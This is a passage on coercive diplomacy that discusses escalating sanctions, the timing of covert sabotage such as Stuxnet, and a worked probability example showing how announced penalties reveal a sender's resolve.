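Alexander George, a political scientist who studied coercive diplomacy, called one common approach the "gradual turning of the screw". The sender begins with mild measures and adds harsher ones until the target gives in. Venteicher gives the example of Iraq, which invaded Kuwait in August 1990. The UN imposed sanctions within days, American troops arrived in Saudi Arabia, and the bombing began the following January. A government that remembers this case might well treat sanctions as a first step towards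 war.

Covert action does not always follow this order. The United States was backing rebels in Nicaragua by the end of 1981 but did not impose a full trade embargo until 1985. Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, was discovered in 2010, two years before the harshest sanctions on Iran's oil and banks took effect. A target under mild economic pressure therefore can't rule out that sabotage has already begun. It might mistake an ordinary fault in its data centre for sabotage and retaliate.

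The target learns more from a restriction if the sender announced it beforehand. Suppose resolute senders carry out an announced penalty 90 percent of the time and others 40 percent. If the target initially sees a 30 percent chance that the sender is resolute, its estimate rises to 49 percent when the sender imposes the penalty, compared with 36 percent for the ordinary sanction in the earlier example. If the sender doesn't impose the penalty by the announced date, the estimate falls to about 7 percent.

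This is a reason to start with a specific demand, such as an inspection, and to name both the penalty for refusal and the step that would follow that penalty. If a sender uses all its economic measures before making any demand, the target has already absorbed the penalties, and the sender can then threaten only sabotage or force, which the target has had no reason to expect.

Announcing penalties also gives the target time to stockpile, and imposing them one at a time takes months. If a project has six months left and each step takes two, the sender has time for only three steps. The sender could save time by combining the demand, the deadline and a costly first penalty in a single message, but the target would then have fewer chances to back down before the sender had to act.
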